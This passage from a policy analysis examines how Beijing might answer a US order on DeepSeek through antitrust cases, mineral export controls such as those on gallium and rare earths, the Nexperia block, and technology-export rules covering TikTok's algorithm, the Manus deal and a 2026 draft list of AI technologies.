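SAMR also pursues Chinese companies, which counts against the idea that it exists mainly to harass foreigners. In September 2026 it was investigating units of Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan, according to The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026). SAMR had just fined Trip.com, a Chinese travel site, 5.2 billion yuan, close to the 6.1 billion yuan that Chinese regulators fined Qualcomm in 2015 over its patent licences.

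Another possible motive, besides retaliation and ordinary enforcement, is to help Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026) includes competition law among the tools that Beijing uses to give them an advantage. Limits on Nvidia's networking products, for instance, could help Chinese competitors even if Beijing had no dispute with Washington.

### The value of an open case

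Beijing can open an investigation with little disruption at home. Chinese phone makers could still buy Qualcomm chips after SAMR opened its case against the company, whereas telephone networks had to find other suppliers when the authorities stopped them from buying Micron's chips. Qualcomm, meanwhile, had to hire lawyers, answer questions and tell its investors about a possible fine.

SAMR can then adjust the pressure in small steps. With Nvidia it went from an investigation to a preliminary finding and then to a "further investigation", which has lasted almost 15 months. It can add a fine or limits on the company's business if talks go badly, or do nothing for another year if they go well. It can close the case just as easily by saying that the evidence was insufficient or that the company has fixed the problem, so Beijing does not have to admit that the case was political or withdraw a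 threat. China can therefore also offer to close a case in negotiations, without lowering a tariff or letting in more foreign goods.

The tactic has limits. If American negotiators think that Beijing opens cases in order to trade them away, they will offer less to have them closed. They will also give less weight to Chinese promises if a case stays open after Washington believes it has kept its side of a deal. The pressure also depends on how much business the company has to lose in China. Qualcomm does a great deal of business there, but Nvidia told investors in May 2026 that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market for data-centre processors. The licensed chips it later sold there made up little of its revenue.

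Beijing could use these cases to respond to the DeepSeek order without opening new investigations. SAMR could issue its final finding against Nvidia without mentioning DeepSeek. Outsiders might instead link the finding to the additional 20% tariff on Chinese goods that Washington proposed in late November 2026, shortly before the truce was due to expire, as Caixin reported.

Nvidia would be an odd target for retaliation over the DeepSeek ban, though. The company has warned investors that US limits on its support for software built on Chinese open models would favour its foreign competitors, and it names DeepSeek among the models whose restriction could hurt its business. It therefore has a commercial reason to oppose extending the ban to private companies, and a heavy fine could make it harder for Nvidia to argue that case in Washington.

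SAMR would find it harder to act against OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not sell chatbots in China, but reviewing a merger could give it more leverage. Nvidia is acquiring Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish and download open-weight models, including DeepSeek's. SAMR could try to review that deal even if it falls below the usual thresholds, and if it did, it might demand that the site keep offering Chinese models on equal terms. If Washington later ordered the site to remove DeepSeek's models, Nvidia would again have to choose between following an American rule and keeping a promise to Beijing.

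## Withholding minerals and components: gallium, rare earths and Nexperia

Export controls on minerals have done more damage than any other tool Beijing has used in its technology disputes. An antitrust case puts pressure on one company, but when China held back rare-earth magnets in the spring of 2025, car factories on several continents ran short of parts, including some whose owners had no role in the dispute.

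The harshest of these controls were already suspended when the ministry made its threat over DeepSeek on 20 October 2026. The suspensions were due to expire on 10 and 27 November. The ministry could have retaliated by letting them lapse, but it extended them.

### China's hold on refining

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mined about 270,000 of the 390,000 tons of rare earths produced worldwide in 2025, or 69%, according to *Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Johnston, 2026). The United States came second with 51,000 tons.

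China has an even larger share of refining, which separates the metals from the ore and from one another. Its share is more than 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A new mine in Australia or California therefore does little for a magnet maker if the ore still has to be refined in China.

China's position is even stronger in gallium, a soft metal used in chips for radar, telecommunications and lighting. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) puts China's share of primary production at 99%. Most gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite, an aluminium ore. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016. China can make 1.6 million kilograms a year, nearly twice world production in 2025, so anyone opening a plant elsewhere has to worry that Chinese producers could flood the market.

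China's dominance in minerals comes more from its industry than from its geology. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) found that China was the largest producer of 39 minerals in 2023 but had a much smaller share of world reserves than of world production. Other countries could build their own refineries, given enough money and time.

### How a licence works

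Suppose a firm in Ohio that builds motors for factory robots orders magnets from a company in Ningbo. The magnets contain dysprosium, so the seller must apply to the Commerce Ministry for a licence. It sends the contract, a technical description and a statement from the Ohio firm saying who will use the goods and for what. The ministry normally has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide.

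The ministry stresses that its controls are "not export bans". A MOFCOM spokesperson promised in October 2025 that all compliant applications for civilian use could get approval. But if the Ohio firm keeps three weeks' worth of magnets in stock, a licence that takes nine weeks will arrive too late to keep its production line running. Officials can also tighten supply without changing any rule, by asking further questions. Beijing also learns from the paperwork which American companies depend on which Chinese parts.

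A general licence removes much of this uncertainty by covering repeated shipments under one approval. China began issuing these licences to selected exporters after the truce, according to Johnston. The White House had described them as effectively removing the controls, but an exporter without one still has to apply for each shipment.

### From gallium licences to a ban

On 3 July 2023 China's Commerce Ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Germanium is used in fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. The ministry cited national security, but the Dutch government had published limits on sales of chip-making machines three days earlier, and the United States had been restricting exports of chip technology to China since October 2022. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, while sellers waited for licences.

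On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them in China's chip industry. It also restricted more types of chip-making equipment, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI processors with data fast enough to keep them running. The Chinese ministry responded the next day with a notice that was much harsher than its previous step and aimed only at the United States.

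The second clause of that notice bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", as People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) explains. Antimony is used in ammunition and flame retardants, and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond in cutting tools. The clause also requires stricter checks on graphite, which is used in batteries. The first clause bans sales of any dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes.

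On 4 April 2025 the ministry again required export licences, this time for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Two days earlier, Trump had announced new tariffs on most of the world, including an extra 34% on Chinese goods. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第18号* (2025) mentions national security and non-proliferation but not tariffs. The controls covered the pure metals, alloys, compounds and some magnets. Unlike the gallium ban, they applied to every destination, so Japanese and German manufacturers needed licences too.

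### The affiliates rule and the October package

Until September 2025, a company on the US Entity List could often keep buying American technology through a subsidiary that was not listed. On 29 September the US Commerce Department's affiliates rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The Chinese ministry complained that the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies and was one of a series of measures Washington had adopted within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid.

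Ten days later, on 9 October, Beijing announced its widest controls so far. The new rules added five more rare earths, leaving only four uncontrolled, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. They also covered refining equipment, some battery materials and industrial diamonds. In Announcement 61, Beijing claimed control over goods made outside China.

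Announcement 61 also has a 50% rule, under which the ministry will normally refuse licences to subsidiaries of foreign companies on its control lists. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observed that this "mirrors" the American affiliates rule. The package includes long lists of alloys and equipment, and officials could hardly have drafted all of it in ten days. They probably had most of it ready and used the American rule as the occasion to issue it.

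The ministry called the package a normal improvement to its export-control system. On 10 October, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and controls on all critical software.

### The 0.1% threshold

Announcement 61 covers certain magnets, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, which are blocks of metal that chip makers use to coat silicon wafers with thin films. According to MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company needs a Chinese licence to export one of these items if listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the item's value.

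Suppose a factory in Osaka makes a $200 motor, and the magnet inside contains 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 0.25% of the motor's value, which is above the threshold, so the factory would need Beijing's permission to ship the motor to Ohio, even though both the seller and the buyer are outside China. If it sold the motor to another Japanese company, it would not need a licence, but it would have to give the buyer a declaration of the percentage of Chinese content.

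If the Japanese buyer then built the motor into a $2,000 robot arm, the 50 cents of dysprosium would be only 0.025% of the arm's value, so it would not trigger a licence requirement for shipping the arm to Ohio. For that amount of dysprosium, the cut-off is a price of $500. The threshold would therefore have affected mainly parts suppliers, and much less the companies that sell expensive finished machines.

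Goods with little Chinese content could still have fallen under the rule. The original text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第61号* (2025), separately covers listed goods made abroad with Chinese technology for refining rare earths or making magnets, and sets no minimum share for them. If the Osaka company's magnet supplier used such technology, the motor could need a licence even with Australian dysprosium.

The ministry would normally reject applications for military uses. It would decide case by case on items for making advanced chips or for research on AI "with potential military uses". Since almost any capable AI model has potential military uses, this clause could have given Beijing some influence over the materials that American AI companies' suppliers need.

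The ministry answered criticism of the rule by pointing to American export controls, which also cover foreign goods with American content, in some cases in any amount. But the American rules had developed over decades, while China gave companies less than two months to trace tiny amounts of Chinese metal through their supply chains.

Beijing suspended the rules on Chinese content and technology on 7 November 2025, before they were due to start on 1 December. No shipment ever needed a licence under the 0.1% threshold, so any damage the rules did came from preparation and uncertainty.

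### Nexperia

China had meanwhile blocked exports of simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, made by Nexperia, a company in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. Many of these chips cost a few cents, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but finishes about 70% of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China. Nexperia's owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that Washington had put on the Entity List in December 2024. The affiliates rule would have extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

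On 30 September 2025, the day after the US Commerce Department announced that rule, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. It cited serious failings in the company's management and a risk to Europe's supply of chips. A Dutch court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, as Nexperia's chief executive. On 4 October, China's Commerce Ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components.

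Carmakers felt the effects within weeks. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and cut output elsewhere in North America. The chips were simple and common, but carmakers have to test a replacement part before using it, and few kept large stocks of something so cheap.

On 1 November, two days after Trump and Xi met in Busan, the ministry said it would consider exemptions. The White House listed resuming Nexperia's exports among China's commitments under the truce. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. By then, Nexperia's headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute with its Chinese unit, so the two governments could not restore normal supply by themselves.

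Beijing treated the Dutch order as a seizure of a Chinese company's property. It responded within four days, and its response shut down production in Mexico. The Nexperia case is therefore the best evidence that Beijing will withhold goods over the treatment of one company. But Wingtech lost control of a business with billions of dollars in annual sales, while DeepSeek had few customers to lose from the US ban.

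### Prices, shipments and factory stoppages

The April 2025 licensing requirement did the most measurable damage. China exported about 1,240 tons of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month because it lacked magnets. Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan for several days because of a parts shortage that news reports attributed to the requirement. Exports recovered in the summer as Beijing approved more applications after talks with Washington.

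In January and February 2026 China exported 10,763 tons of magnets, 8.2% more than a year earlier, but shipments to the United States fell by 22.5% to 994 tons, according to *China's rare earth exports rise, shipments to US fall* (2026). Two months of data can be misleading, and some American companies may have been using up stock.

The quantity of rare-earth compounds and metals imported by the US rose by 169% in 2025, but their total value fell slightly, from $168 million to $165 million. Johnston attributes this to a shift toward cheaper products. The increase therefore does not show that factories can get scarcer elements such as dysprosium, even in the small amounts they need.

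China's December 2024 ban on gallium exports to the United States had uneven effects. According to Schnebele, the average price of gallium imported into the United States rose from $439 a kilogram in 2024 to $580 in 2025, but imports more than doubled, from 11,000 to about 25,000 kilograms. American consumption hardly changed.

The ban hit germanium harder. American imports of the metal fell from 21,000 kilograms to 7,000, according to USGS's *Germanium* (2026). Buyers replaced some of it with germanium dioxide, imports of which rose from 11,000 to 17,000 kilograms. The metal's average price rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to about $4,100 in 2025. Prices inside and outside China had already diverged so far under the 2023 licences that the price agency Fastmarkets began to publish two figures for germanium dioxide, according to its *Discontinuation, replacement of germanium dioxide, in-whs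 China, $/kg price assessment* (2024). Chinese manufacturers therefore paid less for the material than their foreign competitors.

*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) studies gallium and germanium from 2023 to 2025. Some retail prices for high-purity material rose by more than 200%, but the paper finds no fall in American industrial consumption and concludes that China did not gain lasting leverage. This is convincing for these two metals, which American industry uses in small amounts and can partly recycle or buy elsewhere. The conclusion applies less easily to magnets, because a magnet shortage closed factories within weeks.

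### What each side suspended, and until when

The truce after the Busan meeting paused the most recent measures on both sides. Washington suspended the affiliates rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year and reduced its tariffs. Beijing suspended its own port fees and a 24% tariff on American goods but kept a 10% tariff. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, and MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

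Under the truce, exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths controlled in April 2025. The ban on dual-use sales to American military users also stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Gallium exports still required licences under the 2023 rules after the ban was suspended. In December 2025, the month after the suspension began, China's total exports of wrought germanium were 69% lower than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026).

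US treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026, just after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, that the two countries would extend the truce to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the two countries were considering "a bigger deal", and that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

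Both governments carried out the extension in November. The US Bureau of Industry and Security kept the affiliates rule on hold through its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Beijing announced most of its extensions, including the one for the October controls, on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It dealt with the gallium, germanium and antimony ban separately on 24 November.

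| Suspended measure | Government | Original end of suspension | New end of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and diamonds | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| Dual-use export controls on 16 US entities | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
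| 24% tariff on US goods | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Measures against five US subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Affiliates rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

The extensions came with a warning about tariffs. An American court had struck down the emergency tariffs that the truce was partly about, and Washington was planning to replace them under another law. In its notice of 9 November, China's tariff commission said it would watch what the United States did next and adjust its own tariffs accordingly. The Shenzhen summit ten days later produced no new agreement on rare earths.

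Beijing renewed the suspension of its October controls three weeks after threatening countermeasures over the DeepSeek order, and renewed the suspension of the gallium ban a week after threatening them over AI chips. Zhou Mi, the researcher at the Commerce Ministry's academy who had criticised the DeepSeek order in October, told Global Times that the second extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

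Beijing had agreed in September to extend the truce, before the DeepSeek order became public. Letting the October controls resume would have broken a recent agreement between the two presidents and risked bringing back the affiliates rule. The extensions therefore show only that Beijing valued the truce more than a strong reply over DeepSeek.

### What withholding minerals costs China

Withholding these metals appeals to China largely because it loses very little money by doing so, while buyers can lose a lot. The United States imported about $15 million worth of gallium from all countries in 2025, and a car factory without magnets can lose more than that in a few days. Magnet exports are worth more than gallium exports, and Chinese magnet makers did lose orders in the spring of 2025, but Beijing could end those losses by approving licences.

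Leakage is a bigger problem. Japan and Russia, the only other primary producers of gallium in Schnebele's figures, together made about 9,000 kilograms in 2025. The United States imported about 25,000 kilograms that year, during the ban. The difference must have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or Chinese metal resold through other countries. Reuters found a similar pattern in antimony, where American imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped after the ban. The ban forbids such resale, but Chinese inspectors cannot easily track metal once it has left China. Beijing began a campaign against the smuggling of strategic minerals in May 2025.

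The most serious drawback for China of withholding minerals is that customers look for other suppliers. Companies have announced new gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. In November 2025 the Pentagon awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. It had already promised MP Materials, which owns the rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient of magnets, when the market price averaged $69 that year. This guarantee prevents Chinese producers from driving the company out of business by selling cheaply.

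American output of refined rare-earth compounds and metals roughly doubled in 2025, to 8,900 tons, but remained much smaller than China's. Developing expertise may take longer than building plants. MP Materials relied on a Chinese partner, Shenghe Resources, when it developed Mountain Pass, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. An analyst quoted in the article expected China to keep considerable influence until countries such as the United States had their own supply chains.

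Beijing also aims some controls at those future competitors. In June 2026 it barred ten American companies from buying dual-use goods. Some of them were in the rare-earth business, according to the title of Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China targets US rare earth and defence-linked entities with dual-use export ban* (2026). The ban could slow the new plants if they need Chinese equipment or materials.

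Every shortage makes it easier for Western governments to justify subsidizing refineries that would otherwise lose money. China's leverage is greatest before those refineries open, which gives Beijing a reason to use it soon. But using it also speeds up their construction, so Beijing has good reason to save it for major disputes.

China obtained a valuable concession in October 2025. Washington suspended the affiliates rule, an export control it had justified on security grounds, as part of a deal in which China suspended its own new controls. Kumar and Kotasthane are right that the gallium and germanium ban won no comparable concession. The threat to magnet supplies probably persuaded Washington, although Trump also wanted soybean sales and a successful summit.

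### A purchasing ban as a trigger

China imposed each of the main controls within ten days of a foreign measure that did far more damage to Chinese interests than the DeepSeek order.

| Chinese measure | Foreign measure shortly before it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, 3 July 2023 | Dutch limits on chip-making machines | 3 days |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, 3 December 2024 | US chip controls and 140 Entity List additions | 1 day |
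| Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | US tariffs on nearly all Chinese goods | 2 days |
| Block on Nexperia's Chinese exports, 4 October 2025 | Dutch control over Nexperia | 4 days |
| Controls on foreign-made goods and five more rare earths, 9 October 2025 | US affiliates rule | 10 days |

As with the competition cases, some of these gaps may make the pattern look stronger than it is. The Chinese notices mostly cite national security and do not name a trigger. Still, the gallium ban and the Nexperia block came so soon after foreign government actions in the same field that coincidence is unlikely.

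Four of the foreign measures restricted China's access to technology or to a whole market, and the fifth took control of a Chinese-owned company. None was a rule about what a government buys for itself. By early December 2026, almost seven weeks had passed since the DeepSeek statement, much longer than any gap in the table. If Beijing had meant to answer the order with a new mineral control, it would probably have done so by then.

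A broad export control would also be poorly suited to this dispute. Cutting off magnets over DeepSeek would put the truce at risk, invite the return of the affiliates rule and hurt carmakers that have no say in the ban. It would also encourage more countries to pay for their own refineries.

A control on named companies is more plausible. Beijing used one in June 2026 to answer the Pentagon's list, and it could target a few American contractors or AI companies in the same way without stopping the rest of the trade. OpenAI and Anthropic buy few minerals themselves, so the control would have to cover the suppliers of their servers and cooling equipment to have much practical effect. Those suppliers also sell to many other customers.

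The November chip rule is more likely than the DeepSeek ban to trigger a broad export control, because it restricts the technology available to the whole Chinese AI industry, as the American measures of December 2024 did. If Beijing lets the mineral suspensions lapse in January 2027, the chip rule and the tariffs proposed in late November will be better explanations than the DeepSeek ban. Officials could also take longer to approve licences for American magnet buyers, and monthly customs figures would not show which companies were waiting.

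## Controls on exporting Chinese technology: TikTok's algorithm and the 2026 AI list

Customs officers can stop a magnet at a port, but the method for making it can be emailed abroad, as can a trained AI model. Beijing controls many such transfers through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology revise together. The catalogue gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok. In October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding large AI models, the kind that DeepSeek makes.

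### How the catalogue works

The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they need a licence to export. Exporting a technology can mean selling a patent, licensing software to a foreign company or sending engineers abroad to set up a production line.

A solar company in Jiangsu that wants to license a restricted process to a manufacturer in Texas must first apply for a letter of intent, which officials have 30 working days to grant or refuse. It may not begin substantive negotiations without one. After signing a contract, it must apply for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days. Officials can therefore stop a deal over restricted technology before the two sides have discussed a price, whereas an exporter of magnets can agree a sale before applying for a licence.

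The controls generally don't cover products made with a listed technology, according to the Commerce Ministry's question-and-answer text of 16 October 2026. The Texas manufacturer could therefore still buy finished solar panels from Jiangsu.

The July 2025 notice revising the catalogue leaves technologies with both civilian and military uses to the export-control system, which also governs gallium and magnets. In October 2025, for example, Announcement 62 required licences under the Export Control Law for rare-earth refining and magnet-making technology, including drawings, process settings and simulation data. Beijing suspended the announcement with the rest of that month's package of controls.

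When Beijing retaliated against the American import bans in August 2026, it cited the Export Control Law and tightened controls on drone exports specifically to the United States, according to a Shenzhen trade office's weekly bulletin. A catalogue entry, by contrast, restricts a technology for every destination, although officials can still approve a licence for a Brazilian buyer and refuse one for an American.

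Most revisions of the catalogue attract little attention, but the August 2020 revision was much more contentious. The July 2025 revision was the fourth since China first issued the list, according to *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reports that it added technology for making battery cathodes and removed three items.

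### TikTok's algorithm

On 14 August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. On 28 August the Chinese ministries added personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis to the restricted part of the catalogue. TikTok's algorithm fits that description because it chooses the next video based on what a user has watched, liked or skipped. A buyer without the algorithm would have acquired a popular app without the software that kept people watching.

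The notice did not name TikTok, but Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade law, told Xinhua the next day that ByteDance might need a licence and should consider whether to suspend its sale talks. ByteDance said it would comply with the new rules. The sale never went through, and American courts blocked Trump's separate attempt to ban the app, so Beijing did not have to refuse a licence.

The rule mattered again when Washington resumed its pressure. In March 2023 the Commerce Ministry said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and therefore need the Chinese government's approval. A year later Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the American business or have the app banned from January 2025. The law also ruled out continued cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. ByteDance could not satisfy both governments if Washington insisted on a complete break and Beijing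 refused to approve the algorithm's export.

After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed the ban on TikTok. Following trade talks in Madrid in September 2025, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said China and the United States had reached a consensus that included licensing TikTok's algorithm and other intellectual property. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, and a new company took charge of American users' data and of recommending videos to them. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi each own 15% of the company, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The new company retrains the algorithm on American users' data and keeps it on Oracle's servers in the United States.

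ByteDance therefore did not have to give up its most valuable technology. John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, worried that the American app would still depend on a ByteDance algorithm. The catalogue probably helped Beijing get this result, because any buyer had to expect a full sale to need a Chinese licence. But ByteDance also had its own reasons to keep software it uses in its other apps, and Trump wanted to keep a popular app running. The case shows that Beijing can influence a deal for years with a restriction it never formally enforces.

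### Meta and Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can carry out research and other long tasks with little supervision. Its developers founded their company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

On 8 January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. If engineers in China had written the software, moving it to Singapore could itself have been an export. In late April, however, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. It acted under different rules, those on the security review of foreign investment.

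The ministry began by looking at technology exports, but the final decision was not based on them, probably partly because the catalogue did not yet have an entry specifically for AI agents. The investment rules also let Beijing reject the whole purchase, while a technology licence covers only what crosses the border. Even so, a ban after the announcement is a crude remedy, because returning the shares would not remove what Meta's engineers had learned from any code they had already studied.

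Beijing had in effect claimed a veto over the sale of a Singapore company to an American one because the technology came from China. Chinese officials call similar US claims "long-arm jurisdiction".

By July 2026, Chinese officials were considering broader rules. Yang (2026) reported in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* that the proposals would also target foreign acquisitions of advanced technology start-ups and could appear in the next revision of the catalogue. The October draft covers such acquisitions.

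### The draft of 16 October 2026

MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, particularly large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Another 12 concern solar power, and five concern biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

Some of the draft's AI entries cover hacking. They would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and continually alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Vulnerability searches are less dangerous in themselves, since defenders also use them to find and fix flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing was already worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks because of American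 models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Companies could not export large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and would need a licence to export models of any size trained on "important data", the category below it. The draft also bans exports of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and restricts other agents above a set level of performance.

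The list also covers hardware design. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technology for AI chips built in stacked layers, a way of getting more performance from a chip. Chinese companies have had to find ways around Washington's chip restrictions, and Beijing may not want foreign competitors to acquire what those companies have learned.

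### Which models are large enough

According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft sets three thresholds for large models: more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

The first threshold is high. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time on 30 trillion tokens:

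6 × (50 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (30 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>

This is less than a tenth of the first threshold. The same model could have more than 2 trillion parameters in total, so the second threshold might cover it.

The capability threshold is harder to apply because it changes as new models come out. A Chinese model could be in the top ten at its release and drop out three months later, after competitors have released better ones. Its place also depends on which ranking officials use, since a model that does well at mathematics may do worse at programming. Before training a model, DeepSeek's engineers can know how many parameters it will have but not how it will rank when it is finished.

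### What counts as an export

A restricted model would need a licence only for some ways of reaching foreign users, because the ministry's test is whether the technology itself moves from China to another country.

| How foreign users get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or other online service | No licence |
| In a lightweight version on their own device | No licence |
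| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence |
| By downloading newly released weights | Automatic licence |
| From the Chinese developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| As an installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

Suppose a hospital group in Ohio wants to use a restricted model that DeepSeek has not released. If its staff use the model through DeepSeek's website, the weights stay in China and DeepSeek needs no licence. If DeepSeek's engineers install the model in the hospital's own data centre, the weights leave China and DeepSeek must apply for one.

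Chinese controls don't cover the service that sends prompts to China, which Mullin's order mainly warns about. But the local installation, which keeps patients' records in Ohio, would need Beijing's permission. The two governments' concerns are nearly opposite, since Washington is worried about data going to China and Beijing about technology leaving it.

An automatic licence is a light requirement. The ministry's spokesperson described the process as 即报即出, roughly "file and export". The licence would cover open-source releases, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources. The ministry also promised easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. The United States could therefore face slower approvals than a developing country that joins, even without a rule that names the United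 States.

### The duty to register

The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but its registration requirement took effect at once. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the Commerce Ministry's website, even if the export had already begun. The ministry's notice lists three situations that require registration: transferring ownership of a technology to someone abroad, licensing a Chinese technology for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take ownership or control of the company or person that owns it. The ministry can add others. The exporter must identify the recipient and country and state the technology's intended use and expected value.

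The rule on changes of control would cover another purchase like Meta's. The foreign buyer's takeover would trigger the duty if the start-up's technology was still in China, as would an earlier transfer of the technology by the founders to a company in Singapore. Beijing would learn of the deal before it closed, provided the founders admitted that their technology was on the list. Exporters have to judge that for themselves.

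China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes two specialists on the effects. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said registration covered more than traditional technology transfers and could affect investments and corporate deals, particularly in biomedicine. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that most controls are not bans.

Registration lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect. It is unclear whether the ministries had settled on a final version by early December 2026. They opened the previous revision for comment around 2 January 2025, according to 新京报, and issued it on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI list would become final in late April 2027. But the previous revision made only five changes, and the AI list affects an industry both governments consider vital, so it could take longer. Beijing could also move faster if it wanted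 the controls in place for a negotiation.

### DeepSeek's clearance

On 22 October, two days after the ministry threatened "all necessary measures" over the DeepSeek order, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights".

The notice of 16 October requires only registration, not permission. The account's wording suggests that officials had also approved something, perhaps an early version of the automatic licence. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models, so the clearance did not give the company its first access to foreign markets.

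The announcement shows that Beijing wanted to reassure American users in the week of the dispute. Officials could have left DeepSeek's registration pending, which would have made those users worry about future models. Instead, a state-affiliated account publicly reassured them while Washington was telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. That would have been useful to private customers wondering whether to do the same. The draft had also not stopped Chinese companies from giving away new models. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model around this time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

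### Could the list become a countermeasure?

The list came out before the DeepSeek order and had been planned since much earlier, so it did not begin as a response to the order. Reuters reported in July that officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Yang described possible changes to the catalogue on 22 July, two days before the date on the order.

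The ministry also called the revision routine work "not directed at any specific country, region or entity". It had been open about retaliating in August, when it said the American import bans left it no choice but to take the necessary countermeasures, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). If Beijing meant the catalogue as retaliation, denying that it had a target would remove much of the effect.

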